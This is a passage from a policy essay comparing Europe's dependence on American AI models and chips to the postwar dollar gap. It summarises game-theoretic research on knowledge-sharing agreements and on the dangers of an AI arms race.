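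Christakis argues that Washington was not aiming at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and the distinction between Americans and foreigners came from the only law they could use quickly. He is probably right about the motive, but his account should still worry allies about how easily they could lose access. He describes a reported ninety-minute ultimatum, undisclosed evidence and no notice to allied governments, whereas even the GATT required sixty days' notice of withdrawal.

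An example with invented numbers shows why the procedure matters. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 to a group of European hospitals if they have access for five years, but only 20 if Washington cuts them off partway. A weaker model on their own computers is worth 80. They should choose the American model only if they think the chance of a cut-off is below 25 per cent over the five years, or about one in eighteen each year. They would accept less risk if the weaker model were better.

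Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, made the same point about governments when he told Nolan that control by Washington alone might increase its leverage at first but later encourage allies to depend on it less. Brookings adds that the order undermined the administration's own programme to spread American AI abroad.

### Scarce chips, protection and changeable politics

This dependence, which European governments cannot quickly escape, is the closest parallel to the dollar gap. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power. According to Nolan, the EU hopes to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The European Commission's plan for chips, data centres and software calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. Like the French government in 1947, it knows what it needs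 but cannot get enough of it soon.

Washington uses chips as leverage more systematically than it uses models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres applies worldwide. The rule also immediately hinders chip designers based in Israel, an American partner. But the United States itself depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the best chips, whereas in 1947 western Europe had little to sell that Americans needed.

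Allies also want protection again, now partly against attacks that use AI. Anthropic has said it will offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department can withdraw access whenever it sees fit, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Such access is a weaker guarantee than the American divisions that NATO's European members obtained in 1951, because Washington can cut off software in an evening with little harm to itself.

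Domestic politics can still undo an American promise, as it undid the International Trade Organization. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026 (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). Policy on AI models changed even faster. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that explicitly barred compulsory licensing (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Ten days later his administration imposed export controls that critics said amounted to licensing.

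Government departments disagreed too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department announced the November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In the 1940s Congress was often slow to approve a promise, but once it had approved a loan or a treaty, no official could cancel it with a letter. Most AI policy rests on orders and regulations, which the executive can change alone.

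### Trading knowledge for restraint

If allies and rivals cannot rely on American promises, an agreement has to give both sides a reason to keep it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a bargain in which a leader shares some of its technology and a rival gives up the most dangerous research in return. IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

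In the model, two states compete over many rounds, and each knows what the other has done. A state can spend 1 per round on research, which produces a discovery with probability ν. Each discovery by the leader has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later round, and the other state loses κ. An ordinary discovery is worth α per round to a state that alone has it, or half that to each state once both have it. Research can also cause an accident that harms both sides.

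Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

In one of the paper's examples, ν is 0.4 and θ is 0.1, so the leader would need an average of ten discoveries over 25 rounds to reach transformative AI. The laggard would receive about nine discoveries before then. With κ set at 4, a high penalty for losing, the agreement works at only one distance.

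| Gap in discoveries | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard hold back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

A laggard that is very close behind prefers to try to overtake the leader, while a leader that is far ahead expects to win anyway and has little reason to share. If κ falls to 1, no size of lead produces an agreement, because the leader has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

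The gap needs to be medium-sized only if ordinary discoveries are worth enough to keep a distant laggard in the race. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth a great deal, both sides race however large the gap is.

Stafford and Trager also explain why a leader often cannot simply pay a rival to stop. The laggard receives money but no knowledge, so each discovery the leader makes widens the gap. Suppose the laggard would drop out for good at a gap of five, so that the leader would have no reason to keep paying. At a gap of four, the laggard would expect the payments to end and would resume research while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and stop paying at four, which would give the laggard a reason to resume at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the two never make a deal. A single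 large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Cash payments fail in this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. In other cases, only payments work. An agreement does not always require good inspections. The paper finds that sharing can work under some conditions even if the laggard could do research in secret, and under others even if the leader could hide its discoveries.

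The historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build the bomb, but only nine have done so. The treaty is imperfect evidence, because American security guarantees also persuaded some governments, and some studies find that civilian help made recipients more likely to seek weapons.

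Anthropic expects a longer American lead in AI to help talks with China, but the model suggests that a very long lead could leave Washington with no reason to offer anything. Nobody can say where the present gap falls, because the model measures leads in discoveries rather than months. The model also leaves out the possibility that the laggard attacks the leader and any limits on what the leader does after it wins, both of which would matter to Beijing. In Ikenberry's account, weaker states joined the postwar order partly to obtain such limits.

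### Why a race could defeat itself

Besides war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman warn that winning a race to superhuman AI could end democracy at home.

Secrecy would not remove the risk of war. If foreign spies can steal the research, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos, rivals will keep pace. If the research stays secret, rivals may attack the data centres before the project is finished. They might hold back if they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a formal model to reach the related result that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

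A superhuman AI would be hardest to control if it surpassed every other military and every other AI system. To get that far ahead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop and test safeguards. If its owners did keep control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

These dangers do not always make restraint the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad will go ahead. It would stop only if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of China building a system to below 10 per cent.

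Inspection is the weakest part of the argument, as it was of the Baruch Plan. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build superhuman AI would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial work. That is hard to believe if companies train their most capable systems in the same data centres that serve their customers.
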